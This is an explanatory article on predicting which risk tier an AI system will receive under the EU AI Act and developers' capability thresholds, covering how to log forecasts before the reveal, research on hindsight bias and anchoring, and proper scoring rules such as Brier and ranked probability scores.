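# Forecasting the Risk Tier of AI Deployments Before Seeing the Classification

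## Deployment scenarios, risk tiers and forecasts of them

Governments and AI developers sort AI systems into risk tiers, a few ranked categories that each carry consequences such as extra duties, safeguards or a ban. A tier forecast is a prediction of which tier a system will be assigned. The forecaster reads a short description of the system, writes down a probability for each tier, and only then looks at the tier assigned by a tool, a rulebook, an expert panel or a set of tests. Comparing forecasts with assigned tiers over many systems measures how closely the forecaster's judgement follows the scheme, and whether they know when it is likely to differ.

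A recruitment firm wants software to rank job applicants. The software compares CVs with the job description and past hiring data, then gives recruiters a list of the top five candidates, which they may override. Before consulting the law, a hypothetical compliance officer at the firm writes down her forecast of how the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, treats the tool. She assigns 3% to prohibited, 60% to high-risk, 25% to transparency duties only, and 12% to no specific duties. She then opens *Employment*, a page of worked examples from the European Commission's help desk for the Act. The page includes this example and classifies the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the hiring decision, even where recruiters make the final decision.

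The description she worked from is a deployment scenario, an account of what an AI system does, for whom, and with what data, powers and human oversight. The tier she looked up is the classification, and the moment she saw it is the reveal. If she judged from the description alone, without working through the rules, her forecast recorded a risk intuition. If she had expected the tool to carry no specific duties, she would have under-classified it by placing it in a lower tier than the classification does, and if she had expected a ban, she would have over-classified it.

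Small changes to a scenario can move it to another tier. The Commission exempts software that only schedules interviews and software that organises CVs into a searchable database, since neither has a material influence on who gets the job. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs falls outside the recruitment category because the candidate uses it outside the employer's control. A tool that checks applicants' backgrounds and labels them low, medium or high risk is legally classified as high-risk. Several of these products process the same CVs, so a forecaster who knows only that a system is "AI for recruitment" has very little basis for predicting its tier.

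*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025) suggests which details a scenario needs. The researchers watched eleven practitioners at a large company classify their own AI systems under the Act. The practitioners answered with more confidence when the system's purpose, functions and context were clear, and struggled with systems that had many functions or were still under development. The researchers recommend asking for a system's inputs and outputs, intended purpose, user group and human oversight before anyone classifies it. However, the practitioners' confidence does not show that their answers were correct.

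### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose the compliance officer puts 60% on her favoured tier in each of 100 scenarios and is right in 60 of them. She is perfectly calibrated, although her accuracy is only 60%. A colleague who states 95% each time and is right in 80 is more accurate but worse calibrated, because his forecasts imply five errors and he makes 20.

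The difference matters when the firm acts on the forecasts. If it calls in a lawyer whenever confidence falls below 90%, the officer will send all her scenarios for review, at some expense. Her colleague will send none, and one in five of his scenarios will go ahead under the wrong tier.

Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. The applicant-ranking tool turned out to be high-risk, but that one result can't show whether the officer's 60% was too low, too high or about right. A forecaster can also be calibrated without distinguishing between scenarios. If she knows that 30 of 100 scenarios in a collection are high-risk, she can write 30% for every one and be perfectly calibrated on that tier without reading any of them. A useful score must therefore also reward telling scenarios apart.

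### Two meanings of "model output"

People who do this exercise often speak of comparing a forecast with "the model's output", and the phrase covers two different things.

It can mean the tier that a classifying model or tool gives to a scenario. The tool might be a language model that reads the description, or it might be a fixed questionnaire such as the one Schnitzer and colleagues built. Theirs is a decision tree, and the applicant-ranking tool would pass through it roughly as follows:

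1. Does the Act cover the system at all, given where its makers sell it, where people use its outputs, and exemptions such as military use? It does.
2. Does the system meet the Act's definition of an AI system? Yes, if it infers its rankings from data and does more than follow fixed rules.
3. Does its intended use appear on the list of prohibited practices? No.
4. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under other EU safety law? No.
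5. Does it fall under one of the listed sensitive uses? Yes: recruitment.
6. Does one of the exceptions for minor tasks apply, and does the system profile people? No exception fits a tool whose scores steer the choice of candidates.
7. Does it interact directly with people, generate synthetic content, or recognise emotions? If so, transparency duties come on top.

Once someone has answered the questions, the tier follows mechanically. Forecasting the tier therefore means forecasting how a rule will be applied, and familiarity with the rule helps more than familiarity with AI. In the observed sessions, several practitioners who reached the list of prohibited practices considered how somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use, and they often misclassified it as a result. Forecasters who imagine the worst case are likely to over-classify for the same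 reason.

"Model output" can also mean the behaviour of a model under test, from which somebody derives a tier. Testers might measure how much better people can synthesise a dangerous biological agent with a model than with an internet search, then compare the result with a threshold fixed beforehand. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo on a meeting of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes capability tests of this sort as the main way of measuring risk from advanced AI so far. It also notes that such tests put only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, so the forecast is strictly about what the testers will get the model to do. A forecaster can judge a model's abilities correctly and still miss the tier if the testers fail to bring those abilities out.

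Neither forecast predicts actual harm, although the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, can suggest otherwise. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the tiers rest on an abstract assessment, which the legislator and the Commission made for whole classes of use. The applicant-ranking tool is therefore high-risk whether or not it ever treats an applicant unfairly. The paper also notes that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. Capability tests alone don't predict harm either, because they leave out who will use the model, how skilled those people are and what defences they will meet.

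The Oxford memo would narrow that gap by defining tiers by expected harm wherever that can be quantified. For example, it suggests that society might accept a system with an 85% chance of doing minor harm or a 1% chance of doing serious harm, but reject one with a 95% chance of minor harm or a 5% chance of serious harm. The tier would then describe expected harm, but a forecaster would still be predicting the assessors' estimate of it, and the harm itself might occur years later or never.

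### The EU AI Act's categories

The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public summary of the law, presents four levels of risk. The rules for some levels do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules and added prohibitions. The dates below follow European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

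| Category | Examples | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| High-risk systems | Recruitment, credit scoring, exam scoring; AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Mandatory requirements, including risk management | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
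| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes, synthetic text and images | Disclosure and marking | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of output from generators already on the market |
| Everything else | Most AI systems | Voluntary codes of conduct | No mandatory date |

The compliance officer can therefore look up her ranking tool's tier about a year before most of that tier's duties take effect.

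The same system can be subject to both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties, although the table suggests that each system has only one tier. Under Article 50(6) of the Act, *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the transparency duties do not affect the high-risk requirements. If the ranking tool also questioned applicants through a chatbot, it would be high-risk and would have to disclose that applicants were talking to a machine. Schnitzer and colleagues built their questionnaire to report both high-risk status and transparency duties at once. Gasiola and colleagues count only three levels of risk, on the ground that legal scholars do not regard the transparency duties as a distinct level.

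This is a problem for a forecaster because giving the tiers probabilities that add up to 100% assumes that exactly one tier is right. She can instead forecast the highest category that applies, as the compliance officer did when she wrote "transparency duties only", or make a separate yes-or-no forecast for each category. For example, she could give a 90% chance that the tool is high-risk and an 80% chance that it carries transparency duties. These add up to 170%, which is consistent because both can be true.

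She also needs to decide whose classification will count. A provider may conclude that a system on the list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk, and so treat it as outside the high-risk category. *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* requires the provider to document that assessment before selling the system, and doesn't allow the exception for any system that profiles people. Providers have an interest in the lower tier, and Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider uses its freedom over how to measure risk to get that tier. So the tier shown at the reveal may be the provider's own view or the help desk's. Neither is final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Even the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding.

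### Developers' capability thresholds

The companies that build the most capable models write and apply their own risk tiers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for help with making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with making novel ones.

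These schemes classify a model, whereas the AI Act's four categories mostly classify a use. The applicant-ranking tool's tier under the Act depends largely on facts, such as whether recruiters rely on its scores, that have no bearing on whether the underlying language model could help someone build a weapon. One product can therefore have two unrelated tier forecasts. Developers also set tiers separately for each area of danger. A model may cross a threshold in cybersecurity but not in biology, so a forecast can be checked only if it names the area.

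The companies' tiers also don't match one another. Caputo and colleagues describe organisations' approaches as divergent and sometimes incompatible, and argue in their memo for a common standard. Until there is one, a good record of forecasting one company's classifications is weak evidence of skill at forecasting another's.

### Tiers assigned before training

In the examples so far, the forecast is made alongside the classification and doesn't affect it. The Oxford memo proposes making forecasting part of the classification process. Developers would assign a system to a preliminary tier before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. Because there would be no model to test yet, they would estimate what the finished system will be able to do from scaling laws, which are regularities linking a model's performance to the computing power and data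 used to train it.

A developer would act on the preliminary tier immediately. One that expected a dangerous model would protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft from the first day of training, and would start preparing later safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. The developer would then test the model at checkpoints during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training, and, once it was released, whenever the model or the threats around it changed substantially. Each round of tests would show whether the earlier forecasts had been reasonable.

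The memo acknowledges that such forecasts have become harder, because the usual patterns don't hold for models specialised in fields like biological research or for models that gain ability by reasoning for longer when they answer. Partly because measurement will stay uncertain, the memo also recommends safety buffers, which are margins that keep borderline systems out of the lower tier. The buffers should be wider where measurement is poorer and in the higher tiers. A forecaster under this scheme has to include the buffer when predicting the tier. If she uses the capability estimate alone, she will under-classify borderline systems.

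Safeguards also make forecasts harder to score. In the memo, developers are expected to apply safeguards until a system drops into an acceptable tier. If a forecast of "dangerous" is followed by a final classification of "acceptable", the forecaster may have been wrong, or the developer may have acted on the forecast. Scorers can tell these cases apart only if the forecaster specifies whether the forecast is for the system before or after safeguards.

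## Recording a forecast before the result is shown

A forecaster who keeps her forecast in her head may later remember it as closer to the answer than it was, and nobody else can check it. Writing it down before the result is shown solves both problems, as long as the record also states exactly what she was forecasting.

### The procedure

For the applicant-ranking tool, the compliance officer would fill in her log like this:

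1. She copies the scenario into the log, adds anything she had to assume, such as that recruiters rarely look below the top five candidates, and then stops editing it.
2. She names the scheme, its date and the classification that will count. Here she is forecasting the highest category that applies under the EU AI Act as it stands that day, according to the help desk's worked example. She also decides when to cancel the entry if no classification appears.
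3. She writes a probability for every tier. If she wrote only "probably high-risk", nobody could score it, and she would lose the information that she thought transparency duties (25%) about twice as likely as no duties (12%).
4. She gives her reason in a sentence: "Recruiters can override the ranking, but most will simply interview the top five."
5. She writes down the fact that would change her forecast most: "If the software only filed CVs and didn't score them, I'd put 80% on no specific duties."
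6. She saves the entry with a date and time that she can't alter later, for example by emailing it to a colleague.
7. She opens the help desk's page and copies the classification, with its reasoning, next to her forecast.
8. She scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, which is a score that rewards her, on average, for stating the probabilities she actually holds.
9. If the classification differs from the tier she favoured, she writes down the cause.

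The fifth step is the easiest to skip, but it shows whether the forecaster knows which details the tier depends on. Medical researchers sometimes collect similar information. *Evaluating the Influence of a Risk Calculator on Physician Risk Perception* (2026), a randomised trial on pancreatic lesions that can turn into cancer, also identified how high the cancer risk would have to be for clinicians to change their decision.

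The ninth step matters because different causes of a miss need different remedies. Suppose the officer had put 70% on "no specific duties" for the background-checking tool. If she overlooked its risk labels, she needs to read more carefully. If she didn't know that the recruitment category covers such labels, she needs to study the rule. If the scenario omitted the labels, its author needs to rewrite it. Some misses need no remedy, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is sometimes wrong.

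The help desk's view isn't final, so after seeing it she may want to make a second estimate, such as an 85% chance that a court would agree with it. This estimate is useful, but it concerns a different question and draws on information she didn't have before, so she records it in a separate column. It never replaces the first estimate or counts toward its score.

### Hindsight bias

People who learn an outcome tend to overstate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003) introduced the experiments that many later researchers used to measure it.

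He gave students a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the description alone. Four other groups read the same description with an added final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as what had happened. Each group received a different ending, so three of the four endings were false.

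Among the English-speaking students, those who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, people who read an outcome rated it more likely than people who read no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

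Some of this increase could be reasonable, because learning how a war ended is evidence about how such wars tend to go. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who hadn't been told it.

The endings also changed which facts seemed important. The description of the war mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending rated this fact 4.28 on average, and students who read of a British victory rated it 5.78. This is why the officer writes her reason before the reveal. If she wrote it after reading that the help desk treats the ranking as a primary input to the hiring decision, she would probably pick out the same fact and believe she had relied on it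 all along.

Another study that Fischhoff describes is closer to tier forecasting, because its participants made real forecasts. Shortly before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

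This hid their mistakes. Too many of the events that people had originally called extremely unlikely did happen, but almost none of the events they remembered calling extremely unlikely did. Someone who judged her own calibration from memory would therefore have found nothing to correct.

Later reviews found a modest average effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between groups of equal size, so the two results are similar. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, so the averages may overstate the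 bias for descriptions of real cases.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one success and two later failures. In the successful study, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, Seda and colleagues (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between judgements made with and without knowledge of the outcome. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12.

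The size of the bias for risk tiers is therefore uncertain, but forecasters have little protection from it other than recording their forecasts. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies where researchers had tried to reduce it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, concludes that warning people has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. With a dated log entry, the officer doesn't have to reconstruct her forecast.

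The same precaution makes sense when test results determine the tier. Chen and colleagues also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's 1977 experiment on how people judge scientific findings once they know them. They again found hindsight bias, with an average effect of 0.40 among 608 people, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. People who hear that a model has crossed a capability threshold may likewise feel the result was obvious from the start.

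A forecaster with many scenarios also has to decide whether to record all her forecasts before seeing the first result. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* is a replication of a 2023 study in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. The 2023 study found that learning these values was enough to shift people's memories of their earlier estimates, and also improved their estimates for new objects. An officer who looks up the tiers of ten recruitment tools is therefore likely to misremember her earlier forecast for an eleventh, and to forecast a twelfth more accurately than she would have before. If she wants to measure her current judgement, she should record the whole batch first.

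### Anchoring on the classification

Hindsight bias affects how people remember or imagine an earlier judgement. A forecaster who sees the classification before making any estimate has a different problem, called anchoring, in which she starts from the answer she has seen and adjusts too little. Several experiments on advice from AI systems show how much anchoring can change what people write down.

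Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed answers from 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient for 75% of the photographs. For the rest, people who saw its wrong suggestion and explanation straight away found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who worked on the same photographs without any AI. Judging participants by the answers they gave after seeing the AI's mistakes would therefore badly underrate their own ability.

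The researchers also tried three designs meant to make people think harder. One group answered first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. Another had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third saw it only if they clicked a button. Across these three designs, people followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People who saw the suggestion immediately followed the wrong choice 64% of the time.

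This is limited support for deciding first, because the figures combine all three designs and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Waiting may work as well as answering first. The 27% is also far below the 49% people reached alone. Even with these safeguards, final answers were a poor measure of unaided judgement, so a log has to keep the first answer.

Experts anchor too, though the effect in the best comparison was smaller. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI's conclusions together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them, and could then revise it. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw its conclusions from the start reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for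 the group that diagnosed first.

The groups were small, so that gap could partly reflect chance. The AI flagged a finding only when its confidence reached 60%, which allows a more telling comparison. Findings just above and just below that threshold should look much alike to a radiologist. Crossing it raised the chance of reporting a finding by about 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI first, and by about 11 among those who diagnosed first. A classification such as "high-risk" resembles the flag because it also turns a borderline judgement into a definite label.

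The radiologists anchored mainly when judging findings that didn't need urgent care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of the critical findings that the AI had flagged. Perhaps they looked harder when an animal's life was at stake. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, so it is weak evidence that forecasters can resist anchoring in the cases that matter most.

In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) recorded each participant's answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. The 201 participants labelled pictures of plants and animals, choosing from six options. On their own, they were right 36% of the time, with an average confidence of 43%. With the AI's ranked suggestions, they were right 54% of the time, with an average confidence of 57%. The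 AI's top suggestion alone was right 59% of the time. A researcher who kept only the second answers and treated them as the participants' own would have overstated their unaided accuracy by half.

Tools that calculate risk can have a similar effect on professionals. Sacks and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, gave a national sample of surgeons four detailed cases in which the best treatment was uncertain. The surgeons estimated the chances of serious complications and of recovery, with and without an operation, and rated how likely they were to recommend operating. About half of them, chosen at random, also saw figures from a risk calculator. Their estimates of operative risk were closer to the calculator's than the other surgeons' were, but on average they were no more or less likely to recommend an operation.

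That second result is surprising because surgeons' estimates and decisions are usually related. In *Surgeon perception of risk and benefit in the decision to operate* (2016), differences in how surgeons perceived the risks and benefits explained 39% of the variation in their decisions across four cases. *Gist overrides numeric risk perception in surgical decision-making*, a conference abstract, reports a result similar to the trial's from an earlier randomised experiment, in which risk data brought surgeons' numerical estimates closer together but not their recommendations.

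One explanation is that surgeons decide partly on an overall impression of the case, which a new number doesn't change. If so, an estimate made after seeing a tool's output may reflect the tool more than the surgeon's own view of the patient. A compliance officer who has already seen "high-risk" could easily write 90% while still thinking the software is harmless.

### The costs of committing first

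The evidence on whether recording a forecast first takes extra time is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues expected provisional diagnoses to slow the radiologists down, but they did not find this. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds for those who diagnosed first and 152 seconds for the others, though individual radiologists varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. Subramanian and colleagues' participants spent an average of 16 seconds on each picture before the advice and 10 seconds after it, but there was no comparison group that skipped the first answer. None of these participants had to write down a reason or the fact that would change their mind, so a full log entry will take longer.

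People may also dislike the procedure. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the three designs that made them think as more complex than those that showed the AI's suggestion immediately. Across the experiment, people who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The radiologists who diagnosed first rated the AI's advice as less useful than their colleagues did. A firm that asks for forecasts should therefore expect complaints, and complaints alone don't show the exercise is failing.

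A more serious drawback is that people may defend their first answer. The eight radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's conclusions together assessed 10,560 findings and revised only 70 afterward. They changed their minds in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the other radiologists to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

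Some of this was probably justified, because the answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, who often disagreed with each other. But the AI was right on 94% of findings overall, compared with 90% for the radiologists who diagnosed first, so those radiologists probably passed up some useful corrections.

Subramanian and colleagues' participants were much more willing to change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 27% to 50% on plants, which they said they knew little about, and from 48% to 61% on animals, which they knew better. People may hold on to a first answer more firmly when they consider themselves competent. If so, a lawyer who classifies AI systems for a living would behave more like the radiologists, although nobody in these studies tested that directly.

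Committing first doesn't reliably lead to better final decisions. Over all the photographs, including those where the AI was right, Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the designs that made people think and those that showed the suggestion immediately. Fogliato and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy among radiologists who diagnosed first, but the difference was too small for their experiment to confirm. The main reason to record a tier forecast first is therefore to measure how accurate the forecasts are. An organisation that only wants the right tier for its current product can skip the forecast and consult the rulebook or a lawyer.

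If a team keeps a log, the forecaster shouldn't be the only person to explain her misses. Someone who is reluctant to give up her first answer will be tempted to blame the classification. A colleague can read the scenario, her reason for the forecast and the classification, and give a second opinion on the cause of the miss.

### Where the procedure breaks down

A dated entry proves little if the scenario is vague. Given only "software that helps recruiters handle applications", the forecaster might picture a searchable database while the classifier pictures a ranking tool. They could then choose different tiers even though both applied the law correctly, or choose the same tier by luck. The forecaster can also excuse any miss by saying she had a different product in mind. One remedy is to have a third person read the scenario first and list missing facts that could change the tier. The scenario's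 author then adds those facts, and the forecaster and the classifier work from the same version.

Scenario authors who already know the classification can also give it away less obviously, through the details they include or omit. An author who has read the help desk's explanation might write that recruiters "rely mainly on the ranking", and leave out that the software also files CVs and sends out invitations. The forecaster then gets a strong hint that no real product description would contain. Knowing the outcome changed which facts Fischhoff's students considered relevant, so this can happen without any intent to cheat. Authors should therefore write the scenario before looking up its tier, or take the description from a source that had no interest in the classification, such as the product's own documentation. If the scenario is a published worked example, the forecaster may also have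 read it before.

Forecasters can also make themselves look better by dropping misses from the log. Suppose the officer states 80% for her favoured tier in 100 scenarios and is right in 70. She then reviews her 30 misses and deletes 12 because the scenarios were badly worded. She is now right in 70 of 88, or about 80%, and looks perfectly calibrated. Each deletion may have seemed fair, but she never checked her successes for badly worded scenarios, and she would probably have found some there too.

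To prevent this, she can number the entries in sequence and leave cancelled ones visible. She can also ask a colleague who hasn't seen her forecasts to decide which scenarios to cancel, ideally before the reveal. Unfinished entries need the same care, because if she tends to put off looking up the tiers she feels least sure about, her record will fill up with easy cases.

The procedure fails most completely when the forecaster helps decide the classification. This can easily happen under the AI Act, which leaves some of the assessment to providers. If the officer forecasts "no specific duties" and fills in the firm's classification questionnaire the next day, she will face borderline questions, such as whether the ranking really influences who gets the job. The radiologists' reluctance to revise suggests that she will tend to answer in line with her forecast, and her score will then mostly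 measure her consistency.

Some surgeons interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on Surgeon Perceptions of Risk Calculators* said they used a calculator to confirm an estimate they had already made, or to persuade a patient to accept the option the surgeon already preferred. One said that a surgeon who wanted to "stack the deck against surgery" could use calculators to do it. A calculator's agreement with a surgeon is weak evidence for the surgeon's judgement if the surgeon chose when to consult it.

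Forecasts can influence test results in a similar way. A team that has forecast a low tier may stop too early when trying to bring out a model's abilities, and so make its own forecast come true. The simplest protection is to have different people forecast and classify, and to keep the forecasts from the people classifying until they have finished. If one person in a small firm has to do both jobs, she can mark those entries and leave them out when she assesses her calibration.

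A forecast can also lead a developer to add safeguards or change the product. If the firm responds to the officer's 60% forecast of a high-risk classification by removing the ranking and keeping only a searchable database, she should score that forecast against a classification of the original text in the log and open a new entry for the redesigned tool.

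## Scoring tier forecasts

The simplest way to score a log of tier forecasts is to count how often the tier the forecaster thought most likely matched the classification. This hit rate is easy to explain, but it treats a correct forecast at 51% the same as one at 99%, and a miss by one tier the same as a miss by three.

The average signed error also shows the direction of the misses. It is the favoured tier minus the actual tier, averaged across scenarios, with tiers numbered from 1 (no specific duties) to 4 (prohibited). A negative result means the forecaster tends to under-classify, and a positive one means she tends to over-classify.

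Opposite errors cancel out in an average, however. Suppose two people forecast the same ten scenarios and both get seven right. The first places her three misses one tier too low, so her average error is −0.3. The second places two scenarios one tier too high and one scenario two tiers too low. His average error is zero, which makes him look unbiased even though he made the largest single mistake.

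Dropping the minus signs prevents the cancelling but can reward a forecaster for naming a tier she doesn't think is the most likely. Suppose she gives a scenario a 40% chance of tier 1, 25% of tier 2 and 35% of tier 3. She expects to miss by an average of 0.95 tiers if she names tier 1, the most likely, but by only 0.75 if she names tier 2, the least likely, because tier 2 is never more than one step away. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, reject this kind of distance measure because a forecaster can improve her expected score by reporting something she doesn't believe.

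### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A score based on stated probabilities can still reward exaggeration. Suppose the compliance officer believes there is a 60% chance that a tool is high-risk, and her firm awards her the probability she gave to whichever answer proves right. She expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points if she honestly writes 60%, but 0.60 if she writes 100%.

Squaring the errors removes the temptation. Let q be the probability she believes and p the one she writes. Her penalty is (1 − p)² if the tool is high-risk and p² if it isn't, so she expects a penalty of

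q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first part. The second is zero only when p equals q, so she does best by writing what she believes. If she believes 60%, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she writes 60%, 0.28 if she writes 80%, and 0.40 if she writes 100%. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when reporting your true belief is the only way to minimize your expected penalty.

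Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squared errors for weather forecasts because forecasters were tempted to adjust their predictions to suit the scoring system. His version covers any number of categories:

Brier score = Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability given to tier k, and oₖ is 1 for the tier in the classification and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 for a certain and correct forecast to 2 for a certain and wrong one. The officer gave the applicant-ranking tool probabilities of 12%, 25%, 60% and 3%, from the lowest tier to the highest. The tool was classified as high-risk, the third tier, so her Brier score is 0.12² + 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.03² = 0.238.

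The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the right tier:

Log score = −ln(p for the right tier)

The officer's log score is −ln(0.60) = 0.511, and lower is again better. The log and Brier scores differ most when something unlikely happens. If the help desk had classified the tool as prohibited, her log score would have been 3.51, because she gave that tier 3%. If she had given it 0% and moved the 3% to high-risk, her log score would have been infinite, and her average would have stayed infinite however well she forecast later. Her Brier score would only have risen from 1.38 to 1.47.

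Anyone using the log score should therefore assign 0% only to a tier that is impossible. Whether such heavy penalties are appropriate depends on how much neglecting a possible tier matters to the organisation. Both scores are widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, a similar site, uses the log score.

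### Rewarding near misses

Neither the Brier score nor the log score takes the order of the tiers into account. For example, two forecasts are made for a tool that is then classified as high-risk, the third of four tiers. Forecast A gives the tiers, from lowest to highest, 10%, 30%, 50% and 10%. Forecast B gives them 30%, 10%, 50% and 10%. Both have a Brier score of 0.36 and a log score of 0.693, although A puts 30% on a tier next to the correct one and B puts 30% on a tier two steps away.

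The ranked probability score separates them. It adds up the probabilities from the lowest tier upward and compares each running total with the total that a perfect forecast would have reached:

Ranked probability score = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (Pₖ − Oₖ)²

K is the number of tiers, Pₖ is the probability given to tier k and everything below it, and Oₖ is 1 if the right tier is k or lower and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every tier except the highest, where Pₖ and Oₖ are always 1. Some researchers leave out the division by K − 1, so scores from different sources may not be comparable.

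*Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes the formula as the Brier score applied to running totals, so it is easier to follow as a set of yes-or-no questions. With four tiers there are three questions: does the tool carry at least transparency duties, is it at least high-risk, and is it prohibited? Forecast A implies probabilities of 90%, 60% and 10% for "yes". The right answers are yes, yes and no, so the squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.01, and their average is 0.060. Forecast B implies 70%, 60% and 10%, so its squared errors are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.01, and their average is 0.087.

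| Forecast, from lowest tier to highest | Brier | Log | Ranked probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer's: 12%, 25%, 60%, 3% | 0.238 | 0.511 | 0.051 |
| A: 10%, 30%, 50%, 10% | 0.360 | 0.693 | 0.060 |
| B: 30%, 10%, 50%, 10% | 0.360 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 25% on every tier | 0.750 | 1.386 | 0.125 |

The main argument for rewarding near misses is that larger errors usually do more damage. A firm that expects transparency duties and learns that its tool is high-risk has at least started on compliance, while a firm that expected no duties may have done nothing. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) makes the same case for grading disease from medical images. Galdran sorted a model's predictions by each of several scores, discarded the worst, and measured how well the model did on the rest. The results improved faster with the ranked probability score than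 with the Brier or log score. But he measured the improvement with statistics that also penalise distant errors, which favoured the ranked probability score.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, argues against the practice. Football results are ordered too, because a draw lies between a home win and an away win. He points out that a single result can't show which of two forecasts was better, since that depends on the true probabilities. For example, if tools of this kind carry no specific duties 30% of the time and only transparency duties 10% of the time, B is the better forecast, even though A scores better whenever a tool is classified as high-risk.

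The log score can also distinguish A from B in the long run without using the order of the tiers. They tie only when the answer is high-risk or prohibited. When the answer is transparency duties only, A scores 1.20 and B scores 2.30, and the scores are reversed when the answer is no specific duties. Over many similar scenarios, whichever forecaster is closer to the true frequencies will get the better average.

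In one of Wheatcroft's examples, the forecast with less probability on the right answer even gets the better ranked probability score. One forecast gives 57% to a home win, 33% to a draw and 10% to an away win, and the other gives 60%, 20% and 20%. If the home team wins, the first scores 0.097 and the second 0.100, where lower is better.

Wheatcroft also ran simulations based on bookmakers' odds for 39,343 matches. He treated the probabilities implied by the odds as true, drew results from them, and paired each true forecast with a false one taken from another match. The log score identified the true set of forecasts more often than the other two scores, and the ranked probability score did worst when the true and false forecasts were very similar. He leaves open which score is best for choosing between two imperfect forecasters, which is the choice a firm faces, since no compliance officer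 forecasts perfectly.

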